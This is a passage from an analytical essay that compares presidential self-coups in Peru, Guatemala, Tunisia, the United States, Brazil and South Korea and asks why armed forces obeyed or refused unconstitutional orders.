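The difference between conspiracy and rebellion depends on what the armed forces did. Peruvian law defines rebellion as taking up arms, and Castillo has always denied doing so, most recently at a hearing covered in *Pedro Castillo reaparece en audiencia y exige su libertad* (Vega Lavado, 2026). He has a point, because nobody took up arms for him. His judges had a speech and the preparations for it to consider, while the courts that convicted Fujimori's interior minister of rebellion in 2007 had evidence of tanks and detained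 politicians.

The distinction may still lead the Supreme Court to overturn the verdict. The court admitted appeals on 22 October 2026, and its judges asked prosecutors to explain when, and on what basis, conspiracy had been dropped from the preliminary investigation. In the newspaper article *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente*, Romero Calle (2026) predicts that the judges will annul the conviction and order a new trial. On 18 November, Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending and that Torres and Huerta remained free.

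Even if Castillo won, a separate corruption case would keep him in pre-trial detention until March 2027, according to *Pedro Castillo continuará en prisión* (Chávez Cardoza, 2026). He also disputes his removal from office and cites a United Nations working group's opinion that his detention is arbitrary. In July 2026 Peru's Constitutional Tribunal rejected a petition to restore him to the presidency. It found the petition inadmissible, so the complaint that Congress never heard him remains a criticism but is unlikely to change anything. Serrano fared better. He went into exile in Panama, and a Guatemalan appeals court at one point threw out his arrest warrant because nobody had first moved to lift his immunity.

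### How much the armies decided

Pion-Berlin and colleagues, writing before Castillo's attempt, class Guatemala among the failed self-coups that had no military support. That describes the end of the week better than its beginning, because the army tolerated Serrano's move on the first Tuesday and had turned against him by the next. The army's reversal forced him from office, but judges, protesters, exporters and foreign governments had done much to bring it about.

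Outside influence explains less of the outcome in Peru in 2022, because the attempt ended before any could build up. But the army's role was also smaller than it looks. Castillo needed soldiers to keep legislators out of their building, and he seems to have made no arrangement with any commander to provide them. If the joint command had said nothing that afternoon, Congress could still have met and voted. Its statement ended the attempt sooner and probably saved lives, but the more basic cause of failure was that Castillo had not prepared. His army commander had resigned that morning, whereas Fujimori and Montesinos had spent almost two years choosing the officers they would need.

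Desperation helps explain the lack of preparation. Gretchen Helmke, a political scientist whom Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, argues that self-coups become likelier when the stakes are high and presidents believe, sometimes wrongly, that no deal with Congress is possible. Serrano feared impeachment, and Castillo faced a removal vote within hours. A president in that position may go ahead without the army because waiting looks worse, and he is then likely to fail for several reasons at once. This must account for some of the correlation between military support and success, since presidents with time to recruit generals also have time to plan everything else and to wait until the public is on their side.

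Fujimori's commanders wanted Congress out of their affairs, and he offered them that. Castillo had little to offer the commanders of 2022, so they gave up almost nothing by obeying the constitution. Neither a hostile Congress nor the clarity of the law explains much by itself. Both presidents faced a hostile Congress, and the constitution in force in 1992 did not allow Fujimori to close it. His commanders could have read that constitution as easily as their successors read Article 134.

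## Tunisia, 2021: an apolitical army that obeyed

On the evening of 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied invoked an emergency clause to freeze Tunisia's parliament, and within hours soldiers were keeping its members out. The clause was harder for commanders to interpret than the rule in Peru, where the military in 2022 could check whether Castillo's order was legal by counting the cabinets Congress had rejected. Saied was also a scholar of constitutional law, and Tunisia had no court that could rule on his order. The Tunisian army, unlike those of Peru and Guatemala, had never governed the country.

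### A deadlocked parliament and a missing court

Tunisia had been a democracy for about ten years, since protests drove out the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011. The 2014 constitution split the executive between an elected president and a prime minister who needed parliament's support. Saied, who claimed never to have joined a party or voted, won the presidency in 2019 with 73 percent of the run-off vote. The largest party in the new parliament, the Islamist movement Ennahda, held less than a quarter of the seats.

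*Transition Arrested* (Grubman 2022) describes a parliament known for fights, sit-ins and hunger strikes. In January 2021 Prime Minister Hichem Mechichi reshuffled his cabinet and parliament approved the changes, but Saied said several of the new ministers were suspected of corruption and refused to swear them in. By July Tunisia had the worst Covid outbreak in Africa.

A constitutional court might have settled the dispute over the ministers. The constitution required its members to be appointed within a year, but legislators filled only one of their four seats because each appointment needed two-thirds of the chamber. In 2021 they passed a bill lowering the threshold to 60 percent. Saied refused to sign it, partly because the deadline had passed, which would mean that nobody could ever lawfully complete the court. The parties had neglected the court for years before Saied took office, but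 he blocked their attempt to fill it a few months before his self-coup, which the court could have ruled against.

Saied had been courting the army with frequent visits to barracks. In April 2021 he declared himself head of the civilian security forces as well as the military, although the constitution put the police under the prime minister, according to Middle East Eye's *Tunisia*. In May Middle East Eye published a leaked letter, marked "absolutely top secret", that advised him to summon Mechichi and the speaker of parliament, Rached Ghannouchi, to the palace and announce emergency powers. Both men would be held there, and a wave of arrests would follow. Saied did not follow the plan exactly, but its publication gave the high command two months to consider what it would do if he tried something similar.

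### The night of 25 July

After a day of protests against the government and Ennahda, Saied appeared on television in front of a group of officers. He dismissed Mechichi, froze parliament for thirty days, lifted its members' immunity and put himself in charge of the public prosecutors.

Saied cited Article 80 of the constitution, which allows the president to take "any measures necessitated" by an imminent threat to the nation. The article also requires him to consult the speaker and keeps parliament in a "state of permanent session" throughout the emergency. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that Saied pointed to the article's ban on dissolving parliament, implying that he could suspend it. That argument fails because a suspended parliament cannot be in permanent session. Grubman notes that prominent jurists said as much, but supporters filled the airwaves with justifications.

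Army units deployed around the capital, and an Associated Press reporter saw military vehicles heading towards parliament, according to Daily Sabah. Early on 26 July soldiers turned Ghannouchi away at the gates. His deputy, Samira Chaouachi, told them that she and her colleagues had sworn to protect the constitution. According to Sawt Beirut, a soldier replied, "We vowed to protect the nation", and she answered, "As did we." As the soldier understood it, an oath to the nation gave him no reason to check his orders against the constitution, and he could let the president decide what the nation needed.

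Soldiers also kept several officials out of the government's headquarters. Later that day Saied dismissed the defence minister, the civilian who would normally stand between a president and the generals. About twenty plainclothes police closed Al Jazeera's Tunis office.

A week of protests and threatened sanctions had helped turn Guatemala's officers against Serrano. Tunisian officers faced much less pressure, because crowds in several cities celebrated the announcement and Ennahda avoided a confrontation. Two Tunisian polling firms put support for Saied's actions at 87 and 94 percent. In an interview published by the Washington research group POMED, the political scientist Sharan Grewal said he considered all the local figures inflated, partly because people feared that criticism could bring them before a military court. But even the lowest figure, from a Zogby poll, was 49 percent.

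### How thirty days became a new constitution

Saied extended the measures indefinitely after 29 days. On 22 September he issued Decree 117, which suspended all of the constitution except its preamble and two chapters and let him legislate by decree. In March 2022 he dissolved parliament, although he had earlier said Article 80 did not allow it. He put a new constitution to a referendum on 25 July 2022, exactly a year after the takeover. It passed with 94.6 percent of the vote on a turnout of 30.5 percent (Boussel 2022, *Tunisia*). Soldiers guarded the polling stations. The new constitution concentrated power in the presidency and left parliament with little influence.

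After closing parliament, the army also supported the self-coup through its courts. Amnesty International reported in November 2021 that military prosecutors and judges had investigated or tried at least ten civilians in three months, while human rights groups had documented at least six such cases between 2011 and 2018. The television presenter Amer Ayad was jailed pending an investigation after he criticised Saied and quoted a poem about a dictator on air. A military court sentenced the activist Slim Jebali to a year in prison over Facebook posts.

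Another defendant, the legislator Yassine Ayari, had called the takeover a military coup. He had earlier done as much as anyone to make the army popular. In January 2011, as a blogger, he claimed that the army's chief of staff had refused Ben Ali's order to shoot protesters. Some months later, he admitted that he had made the story up.

Trials like these were possible before Saied because the democratic parliaments had left in force a military code that punishes insults to the army's dignity with up to three years in prison, as Amnesty International UK explains. The president has the final say over appointing military judges, so the code gave Saied a court system more dependent on him than the ordinary one.

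The army was more reluctant to face crowds. Before large protests on 1 October 2021, soldiers withdrew behind parliament's gates and left the police to handle the demonstrators. In June 2022 the journalist Saleh Attia said that the army had refused Saied's order to surround the headquarters of the UGTT, the main trade union federation. The authorities arrested him, but his claim remains unproven. The arrest is poor evidence either way, because a government might punish a false report about the army as readily as a true one.

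Foreign pressure was weak. The United States halved military aid, but only gradually, and the State Department certified to Congress that Tunisia's military was still apolitical and professional, according to Grewal's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*. In September 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Tunisia to repeal the emergency decrees, set up an independent constitutional court and return to constitutional democracy within two years, according to the International Commission of Jurists. Tunisia later withdrew the right of non-governmental organisations to petition the court, according to The North Africa Post's *Tunisia leaves African Union's Human Rights Court*.

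Saied remained president after an October 2024 election that critics said he had kept rivals out of. Réalités' *Tunisie : quatre nouveaux ambassadeurs remettent leurs lettres de créance à Kaïs Saïed* (2026) shows that he was still receiving ambassadors at the palace on 2 December 2026. In June 2026, a court sentenced Ghannouchi, who is 85, to life in prison.

However, the regime now looks less secure. On the fifth anniversary of the takeover, thousands marched in Tunis to demand that Saied resign, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Tunisians mark fifth year of emergency rule* (2026). The march followed more than a week of blackouts in a heatwave. Euronews' *Tunisia marks Saied's 2021 takeover anniversary amid deadly blackouts* (2026) cites reports of 150 to 200 deaths, which the authorities have not confirmed. By August the opposition was trying to unite against a weakened Saied, according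 to Africa Intelligence's *With Saïed weakened, opposition looks to unite again* (2026). The next legislative elections are due in November or December 2027.

### What officers told Sharan Grewal

Grewal interviewed Tunisian officers in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the army had agreed to close parliament. His answer, in *A Paradox of Professionalism*, is that the army complied because earlier rulers had kept it out of politics, and he gives three ways in which this happened. (The case also helped to inspire his general theory of which armies back presidents, which a later section tests.)

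Grewal's first explanation is that a neglected army is easy to win over. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Habib Bourguiba, the first president, underfunded the armed forces, barred soldiers from voting, and housed the National Guard in the interior ministry so that it would not conspire with the army. In 1991 Ben Ali accused 244 military men of plotting against the state. To officers with that history, modest favours meant a lot. Grewal writes that before the takeover Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the Covid response, and promoted top officers to ranks they had rarely held. But Middle East Eye dates the first ministries for military men to October 2021 and January 2023. The dates matter because only a post granted before the takeover could have been an inducement; a later one would have been a reward or the fulfilment of a promise.

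The second explanation is professionalism. The officers had learned that a proper army stays out of politics, and they thought that refusing the president would itself be political. One army general told Grewal that saying "no, this is unconstitutional" to Saied "would have been intervention into the political arena", and asked whether that would have been acceptable, or better for the country. Mokhtar Ben Nasr, a retired colonel-major, told a newspaper that the military must carry out the president's orders "while remaining neutral". He seems to have meant that the soldiers had not themselves chosen which side to help. They were not neutral in any ordinary sense, since they locked one side of a constitutional dispute out of its building.

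Grewal's third explanation is that officers sympathized with Saied. The neglected army did not attract the sons of the elite, so its officers came largely from other groups and liked Saied's promise to clean up a corrupt system. Some of the best evidence comes from March 2020, sixteen months before the takeover, when officers could not yet have been making excuses for obeying his order. A retired colonel-major told Grewal that he had no confidence in the politicians, "because they only want power and money", and a retired brigadier general complained of legislators who could not write a paragraph.

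The general's remark is weaker evidence, because an officer who has helped to close a parliament has good reason to present doing so as a duty, as Peru's commanders did. The officers Grewal quotes in the POMED interview had also retired, so they can describe the army's outlook but not what its commanders said to each other that night. In *Soldiers of Democracy?*, Grewal (2023) also draws on more than 140 interviews with civilian and military leaders and three surveys of military personnel, across Tunisia and Egypt.

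The second and third explanations are also less compatible than Grewal's list makes them appear. Officers who obeyed out of professional duty would have done the same for a president they despised, whereas if they obeyed because they agreed with Saied, their neutrality was partly luck.

### Did the generals want something for themselves?

In *Coup in Tunisia*, Bou Nassif (2022) argues that the generals wanted a strong leader who would help them consolidate the political and financial gains of the previous decade. Successive governments had raised military spending to fight jihadist attacks, with American help, and Boussel reports that the army's budget tripled after the revolution. But the elected governments that Saied attacked had approved much of that money, so greed alone would not explain why the generals turned on them. The generals would also have had to believe that a deadlocked parliament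 would do little to protect their gains. Bou Nassif says only that such demands "may be" the reason.

Both scholars think that the army stood to gain. They differ on whether the generals had a political preference of their own or would have obeyed almost any elected president who gave the order. *The Military and Politics in Tunisia* (2025) is closer to Bou Nassif and describes the army as an interventionist political actor, particularly since the power struggle that began in 2019. *The Historical Origins of Undemocratic Norms* instead attributes the army's compliance to the fact that nobody had settled what it was allowed to do after 2011. On that view, the general who spoke to Grewal was guessing at a professional rule more than applying one.

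Records from before 25 July would help most in deciding between Bou Nassif's and Grewal's explanations. Evidence that generals urged Saied to act, or bargained over budgets and posts, would support Bou Nassif. Evidence that commanders learned of the plan late and asked only whether the president had the authority would support Grewal. Surveys could also help by comparing officers whom Saied had promoted with those he had passed over. If both groups were equally willing to obey, that would point to professional duty or shared sympathies. Asking officers whether they would obey a similar order from a president they disliked could separate those two motives.

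The best evidence would be the army's response to an order that went against its interests. The withdrawal behind the gates in October 2021 suggests that the army did not want to fight for Saied, but it fits either account, because firing on crowds would have both violated the army's professional norms and ruined its popularity. If Attia's story about the UGTT were true, it would weaken the idea that officers felt unable to judge a president's orders.

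Saied's present difficulties may better test why the army obeys him. If it is loyal to the office, it should stay with him until he loses it lawfully, but generals who backed him because they wanted a strong leader would have less reason to stay if he weakens. For now, the evidence suggests that professional habit and sympathy explain the army's quick obedience in July 2021, and that self-interest helps explain why it stayed with him after he discarded the constitution.

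### Why legal cover makes an order harder to refuse

Grewal calls orders like Saied's "quasi-legal but undemocratic". Such orders are hard to refuse because part of them may be lawful. The constitution left it to the president, in the first instance, to judge whether Tunisia faced an imminent threat. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, noted at the time that people disagreed about whether economic crisis, a drifting parliament and Covid amounted to one. Freezing parliament breached the constitution much more clearly. But a soldier at the gates received a single instruction, to keep people out, and the president defending it knew more constitutional law than nearly anyone in uniform.

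An officer who doubts such an order also risks more by refusing it than by obeying it. If he refuses an order that turns out to be lawful, he has disobeyed his commander-in-chief in an emergency, but if he obeys one that turns out to be unlawful, he can say that he relied on the president's reading of the constitution. Kamel Jendoubi, a former human rights minister, told Middle East Eye that soldiers who followed Saied could say they were playing their role, since he headed the armed forces and had won a democratic election.

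Officers can refuse orders more safely when many refuse together, which is easier when each expects the others to see the same violation. Article 134 made the violation clear to Peruvian officers in 2022, but the reading of Article 80 was contested in Tunisia, so officers there had no common signal. A constitutional court could have provided one, as Guatemala's did in 1993.

The thirty-day limit also mattered, because an officer could tell himself that he was guarding an empty building for a month. Saied suspended most of the constitution in September, after parliament had been shut for eight weeks. This was his most openly illegal step, but the soldiers only had to stay where they were. It required no new order to them, so an officer who would refuse only flagrantly illegal orders might never have received one.

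Grewal argues that officers should not have to judge constitutional questions alone, a difficulty that also faces anyone designing AI to refuse illegal orders. He sensibly proposes legal offices inside defence ministries and a channel through which armies and parliaments could refer doubtful orders to judges. But Tunisia would have needed a court to hear the referral, and the judges would have had to rule before the soldiers reached parliament. An interim rule would also have helped, such as one forbidding soldiers to bar legislators from their chamber until a court had approved it. The lack of a court would then have worked against Saied, because nobody could have given that approval.

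## The United States, 2020–21, and Brazil, 2022: defeated presidents without military backing

Donald Trump, who lost the American presidential election of November 2020, never gave the armed forces an instruction comparable to the one Tunisia's soldiers followed at the gates of parliament. Jair Bolsonaro, who narrowly lost Brazil's election in October 2022, sought his service commanders' support before issuing any decree, but they were divided. Both presidents wanted to overturn an election result, which self-coup attempts seldom achieve, and both left office when their terms ended.

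### Trump's campaign against the count

American states certify their own presidential results, and Congress then counts the electoral votes at a joint session where the vice president presides. The count had long been a formality. Courts rejected Trump's claims of fraud dozens of times, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe other ways he tried to overturn the result. He pressed Justice Department officials to declare the vote irregular and telephoned election officials in states such as Georgia and Arizona to get their results reversed. He lobbied his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject the results on 6 January 2021. He also summoned supporters to Washington for that day, promising on Twitter that it "will be wild".

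At a rally on January 6, 2021, Trump told the crowd to fight and to march to the Capitol. Thousands of people pushed past the police and halted the count of electoral votes. The National Guard, a part-time force that states and the federal government call out in emergencies, eventually helped clear the building. Congress resumed the count that evening and confirmed Joe Biden's victory overnight.

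Pion-Berlin and colleagues call this a self-coup attempt because they think it meets every part of their definition. Their case depends heavily on the claim that Trump instigated the attack. They point out that he knew armed extremists were among his followers, that such groups had planned for weeks on social media, and that some rioters said after their arrest that they had acted on his instructions. The rioters' statements are the weakest evidence, since defendants facing prison have good reason to blame him. The planning shows that somebody organized the attack, but not that Trump did.

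In Asia Times, Chin and Wright also classify Trump's actions as a self-coup attempt, but they base this on his pressure on local officials and on Pence. Their classification is easier to defend because it does not require proof that he wanted violence.

### The case against the label

Trump has always maintained that he won the election and was contesting a fraud. His defenders point out that he also told the crowd to protest "peacefully and patriotically". In their view, he was pressing a grievance, and the people who broke into the Capitol were responsible for their own crimes. Another objection is that a self-coup uses the state's own force against another branch of government. The attackers were civilians, so "riot" or "insurrection" may be a better term for the attack.

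These objections are stronger for the riot than for the pressure on officials. Even if Trump sincerely believed the fraud claims, Pence had no power to discard the votes of whole states. Trump's conduct during the attack also weighs against reading his speech as peaceful. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, he watched on television and refused requests to call his supporters off. But the objection about force does identify an unusual feature of the case. Serrano and Castillo announced orders that soldiers or police would have had to enforce, while Trump's plan depended on officials miscounting votes and, in the end, on a crowd.

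The House of Representatives impeached Trump for inciting an insurrection, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2021. In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted him on four counts, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, and he pleaded not guilty. The Supreme Court held in July 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for their official acts. Trump won that November's election, and the special counsel, Jack Smith, dropped the case because Justice Department policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president. The judge dismissed it on 25 November 2024, before any trial and without ruling on the strength of the evidence. A year later a prosecutor in Georgia dropped a parallel state case.

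### An army with no order to refuse

Pion-Berlin and colleagues find no evidence that the military backed the attack. They argue that military leaders had been signalling for months that they would not help, and they trace this to 1 June 2020. Trump was then considering using the Insurrection Act, an 1807 law that lets a president use active-duty troops for law enforcement, against protests over police brutality. That day, the authorities forcibly cleared peaceful protesters from a square near the White House. Soon afterwards, the defence secretary and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, walked across it with Trump, who was on his way to a photo opportunity at a church.

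Both men later apologised. Milley did so in a speech he had not cleared with the White House, and when Trump rebuked him he replied that he could "never allow the politicization of the uniform". In November, at the opening of the US Army's museum, he said that soldiers swear no oath to "a king or a queen, a tyrant or a dictator", with the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, sitting nearby. Milley could only warn, because the chairman advises the president and commands no troops.

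Miller later testified that Trump had told him to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators coming to Washington, and to use the National Guard if needed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues call this the closest Trump came to directly ordering the armed forces to facilitate the invasion. That reading is strained, because protecting a demonstration is an ordinary task for the Guard and an officer who received the instruction would have had no reason to refuse it. Miller also believed that Trump and his advisers were contemplating martial law, but they never declared it.

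The Guard was slow to reach the Capitol, and the delay helped the attackers. Pion-Berlin and colleagues blame the president alone, although they acknowledge that accounts of the delay differ. Part of the cause may have been the lesson officers took from June. They had spent seven months resolving to keep soldiers out of politics, so they had reason to hesitate before sending troops to the legislature during a disputed count.

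On 12 January the Joint Chiefs, who include the heads of all the services, told the whole force in a memorandum that disrupting the constitutional process was "against the law" as well as against their traditions, values and oath, and that Biden would be inaugurated. The memorandum came six days after the riot, but it may have mattered in the eight days before the inauguration, because every officer could infer from it how the others were likely to see an order to stop it. Tunisian officers had no such signal in 2021. Milley later told the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa that 6 January had been a coup attempt and "treason".

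It is hard to know how much these warnings achieved. Trump may have held back from asking the generals because he expected them to refuse, or he may never have planned to use them. The public record would look the same either way. In their nine-case comparison, Pion-Berlin and colleagues count the United States as a failure without military support. That is accurate, but it groups an army that nobody asked with armies that were asked and refused.

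### Bolsonaro's draft decree and his three commanders

Bolsonaro, a former army captain, had long attacked Brazil's electronic voting machines, which an independent audit found reliable, according to Chatham House's *Bolsonaro is guilty* (2025). *Timeline of the 2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot* records that the heads of the army, navy and air force all resigned during a crisis in 2021. Their replacements were General Paulo Sérgio Nogueira in the army, Admiral Almir Garnier Santos in the navy and Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior in the air force. When Nogueira became defence minister in April 2022, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes succeeded him as head of the army.

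After his defeat by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Bolsonaro called these men to a series of meetings. In March 2024 the Supreme Court released statements that two of them had given to the federal police. According to JURIST's *Former Brazil military officials say former president Bolsonaro called meetings* (2024), Freire Gomes said Bolsonaro had told the three commanders and Nogueira that he wanted to create a commission on the election. A draft decree was discussed at a meeting on 7 December 2022. Five weeks later, police searching the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister, found a similar text. According to *2022–2023 Brazilian coup plot*, that text would have used a "state of defence", one of the emergency powers in Brazil's constitution, to annul the election result. It also accused the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, of bias and abuse of power.

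Like Saied's use of Article 80, the draft presented an illegal act as the exercise of a real constitutional power. But Saied's soldiers received their order at a gate at night, whereas Brazil's commanders heard about the idea privately over several weeks and could take advice before anyone had signed anything.

Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior told the police that they had both refused. They also said that Garnier had offered the navy's support at several meetings, according to The Star's *Former Brazil military chiefs implicate Bolsonaro in coup conspiracy* (2024). The two men disagreed on whether Freire Gomes had also threatened to arrest the president, as Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024) reported.

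Both witnesses had an interest in saying they had refused, particularly once the police were investigating which officers had agreed to take part. The best corroboration comes from messages sent at the time. Police found that General Walter Braga Netto, a former defence minister, had used WhatsApp to pass on harsh criticism of senior officers who would not join the plot, including both commanders, and instructions to attack them. The plotters would have had little reason to attack commanders who were cooperating.

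Prosecutors alleged that the plot included a plan to kill President-elect Lula, and Newsday reported their evidence that a federal police officer had infiltrated his security team. The alleged plan did not require the service commanders' consent, but the plotters would have needed it to hold power afterwards.

### Pressure from Washington

Grewal writes in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that American pressure "reportedly" was what decisively convinced Brazil's generals not to back Bolsonaro, and he contrasts this with the mild response to Saied. The claim is plausible because Brazilian officers had much to lose from a break with the United States. But "decisively" is hard to support, since Washington's warnings presumably applied to all three services and the admiral was apparently still willing to go ahead. The warnings could have strengthened Freire Gomes's resolve without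 being the reason for it.

Garnier's reported offer to help also fits poorly with Grewal's other remark about Brazil, that politicized armed forces have fewer qualms about refusing a president. The other two commanders' conduct fits the remark, but Garnier belonged to the same politicized armed forces.

Foreign pressure also depends on who governs the country applying it. By August 2025 Trump had returned to office and imposed 50 percent tariffs on Brazil, citing Bolsonaro's prosecution, which he called a "witch hunt", according to Michigan Public's *Brazil's ex-President Bolsonaro sentenced to 27 years for coup plot* (2025). Brazilian generals weighing a similar request that year could not have counted on Washington to oppose it.

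### The riot of 8 January 2023

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked government buildings in Brasília, including Congress and the Supreme Court, and called for Lula's removal. The riot resembled the attack on the US Capitol two years earlier, but Trump was still president on 6 January 2021, while Bolsonaro had already left office and could no longer give soldiers orders. His supporters could only hope that the army would remove Lula, which would have been a military coup rather than a self-coup.

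Many of them had camped outside army headquarters for weeks beforehand. A congressional inquiry later accused Freire Gomes of neglecting his duty, noting that his official residence was nearby. He denied Bolsonaro the army's help, but he did not make the president's proposal public at the time or clear the camp, where protesters were asking for much the same thing.

### The verdicts and the defence

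On 11 September 2025 a five-judge panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro by four votes to one on counts including attempting a coup, attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence, and taking part in an armed criminal organisation. He received a sentence of 27 years and three months. Correio da Manhã (2025) lists the sentences of his associates: 26 years for Braga Netto, 24 each for Garnier and Torres, 21 for General Augusto Heleno and 19 for Nogueira. Azedo (2025), in *Condenação de Bolsonaro é marco da história republicana*, noted that Brazil had never before convicted a former president, or officers of the highest rank, of attempting a coup.

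Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) reported that in December the panel convicted five of six defendants in a second group, including Mário Fernandes, a retired general, and Silvinei Vasques, the former head of the highway police. Fernandes was sentenced to 26 years and six months and Vasques to 24 years and six months, according to Correio Braziliense's *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe* (2025).

Bolsonaro denied everything, and his lawyer Celso Vilardi argued that no evidence linked him to a plot. Bolsonaro told the court that he had only discussed options that the constitution allowed. His defence raised a serious legal question, because he never signed the decree and no military unit moved. Even Castillo, who announced that he was dissolving Congress, was convicted only of conspiracy. Brazilian law, however, makes the attempt itself a crime, and the Procuradoria-Geral da República, the prosecutor-general's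 office, told the judges not to treat the acts as harmless daydreams. Nogueira's lawyer weakened Bolsonaro's position by arguing that Nogueira had tried to talk the president out of exceptional measures, which implied that Bolsonaro had been considering them.

The complaints about procedure are harder to dismiss. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had opened and led the investigation, and the alleged assassination plan had named him as a target, yet he also judged the case and wrote the lead opinion. Justice Luiz Fux voted to acquit Bolsonaro in a dissent that took 13 hours to read, and said the full court of eleven should have heard the case. The defence's appeal, *Embargos de Declaração* (2025), alleged omissions and contradictions in the judgment. Moraes (2025), in *Referendo nos Sétimos Emb.Decl. na Ação Penal 2.668*, declared the conviction final on 25 November 2025 and ruled out a further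 type of appeal because it required two votes for acquittal and Bolsonaro had one. These objections bear on whether the trial was fair, but they give much less reason to doubt the accounts of two commanders whom Bolsonaro had appointed.

Bolsonaro's punishment has since softened. Bolsonaro, who is 71, moved to house arrest in March 2026 because of his health. Congress also overrode Lula's veto of a law that stops judges from adding together the sentences for a coup and for abolishing democratic rule when both crimes arose from the same events. In October, Lula beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio in the presidential run-off, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026).

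On 6 December 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the law, according to Gazeta de Novo's *STF forma maioria a favor da Lei da Dosimetria* (2026). The remaining judges had until 15 December to vote. Moraes wrote that the constitution does not require maximum punishment. Justice Flávio Dino agreed with reservations, stressing that the law reduces sentences without granting an amnesty, which he would have considered unconstitutional. The law could cut Bolsonaro's term to 20 years, according to O Dia's *STF forma maioria para validar Dosimetria, que beneficia Bolsonaro* (2026).

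Brazil's armed forces have not yet disciplined their own members. A military court will decide in 2027 whether Bolsonaro and four of the convicted officers lose their ranks, and they will continue to receive military pay until then, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Julgamento de Bolsonaro e militares golpistas no STM é adiado para 2027* (2026).

### How few people had to refuse

The American armed forces stated their position in advance, in speeches and a memorandum, and nobody tested it. In Brazil, the president directly asked three commanders whether they would support him, and two refused. The army's refusal mattered most, because the army is by far the largest service and neither ships nor aircraft could have held the capital for long. According to trial evidence reported by Newsday, the plan likewise failed because the army commander did not support it.

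So the outcome depended largely on one general, Freire Gomes, who had commanded the army for only eight months. If Bolsonaro had kept Nogueira in that post and chosen someone else as defence minister, he would have been seeking the army's support from a man whom the Supreme Court later convicted of joining the plot. Nogueira might still have refused to send troops, especially if his lawyer's account is true. Bolsonaro could also have dismissed Freire Gomes and looked for a more willing successor, though he had only about three weeks left in office after the meeting of 7 December.

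A different army commander would still have needed regional generals to pass the order down, and some of them might have refused. Verfassungsblog (2025) nevertheless criticises the judges for treating the convicted officers as isolated wrongdoers in a sound institution, and for praising two commanders who turned the president down but then did nothing to stop him. The criticism is fair, because a private refusal was enough to deny Bolsonaro the army but left the plotters free to try again with someone else. The prosecutor-general charged 34 people, 24 of them military, so a willing commander could have found help easily.

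## South Korea, 2024: troops who obeyed in part

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly to stop its members from voting against it. Bolsonaro had consulted his commanders beforehand and failed to win over the army, but Yoon's senior commanders mostly did as he asked, and helicopters landed special forces at the Assembly within ninety minutes of the declaration. The legislators still managed to vote, partly because officers below those commanders carried out his orders slowly or not at all.

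### Yoon's dispute with the Assembly

The opposition controlled the Assembly throughout Yoon's presidency. It had introduced 22 motions to impeach his officials, passed bills that he vetoed and cut his 2025 budget in committee. Yoon complained of these actions and also claimed that fraud had tainted the country's elections. The Constitutional Court later considered each complaint and found no emergency. According to *Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court's Ruling on the Impeachment* (2025), only two impeachment trials were under way the night he declared martial law, the disputed bills had not taken effect, and the full Assembly had not yet voted on the budget.

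The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in "time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" (Diritti Comparati, *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*). The president must notify the Assembly, and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. But the Assembly cannot veto a declaration in advance, which Kuhn (2025) identifies as a weakness in *Lessons from self-inflicted blows to democracy in South Korea and the U.S.* Yoon could therefore declare martial law alone, but to keep it he had to prevent 151 of the 300 legislators from voting to end it.

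### The night of 3 December

The sequence of events below draws on the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, and Diritti Comparati.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television, blaming "anti-state forces" |
| Soon after | About 1,900 police block the entrances to the Assembly, and some legislators climb the walls |
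| 11:25 p.m. | General Park An-su, the army chief of staff, becomes martial law commander. Decree No. 1 then bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| Around midnight | More than 200 soldiers enter the Assembly grounds. About 60 legislators are inside the building |
| After midnight | Soldiers break windows to get into the main building, where staff have barricaded the entrances |
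| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to lift martial law |
| About 4:30 a.m. | The government lifts it |

The soldiers at the Assembly came from the Special Warfare Command, which trains the country's commandos, and the Capital Defence Command, which guards Seoul. Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission, where they restricted access, took the duty officers' phones and filmed the computer systems. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers at all sites.

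The troops withdrew soon after the vote, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), although Yoon did not agree to lift martial law for more than three hours. The vote seems to have given commanders a lawful reason to leave, as the Constitutional Court's ruling did in Guatemala, but the South Korean commanders acted the same night.

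### What the generals did with their orders

Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, passed on the president's orders in full. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told him to send troops to the Assembly, and that Kim told the counter-intelligence commander to track 14 people, including the Speaker and party leaders, so that they could be detained if necessary.

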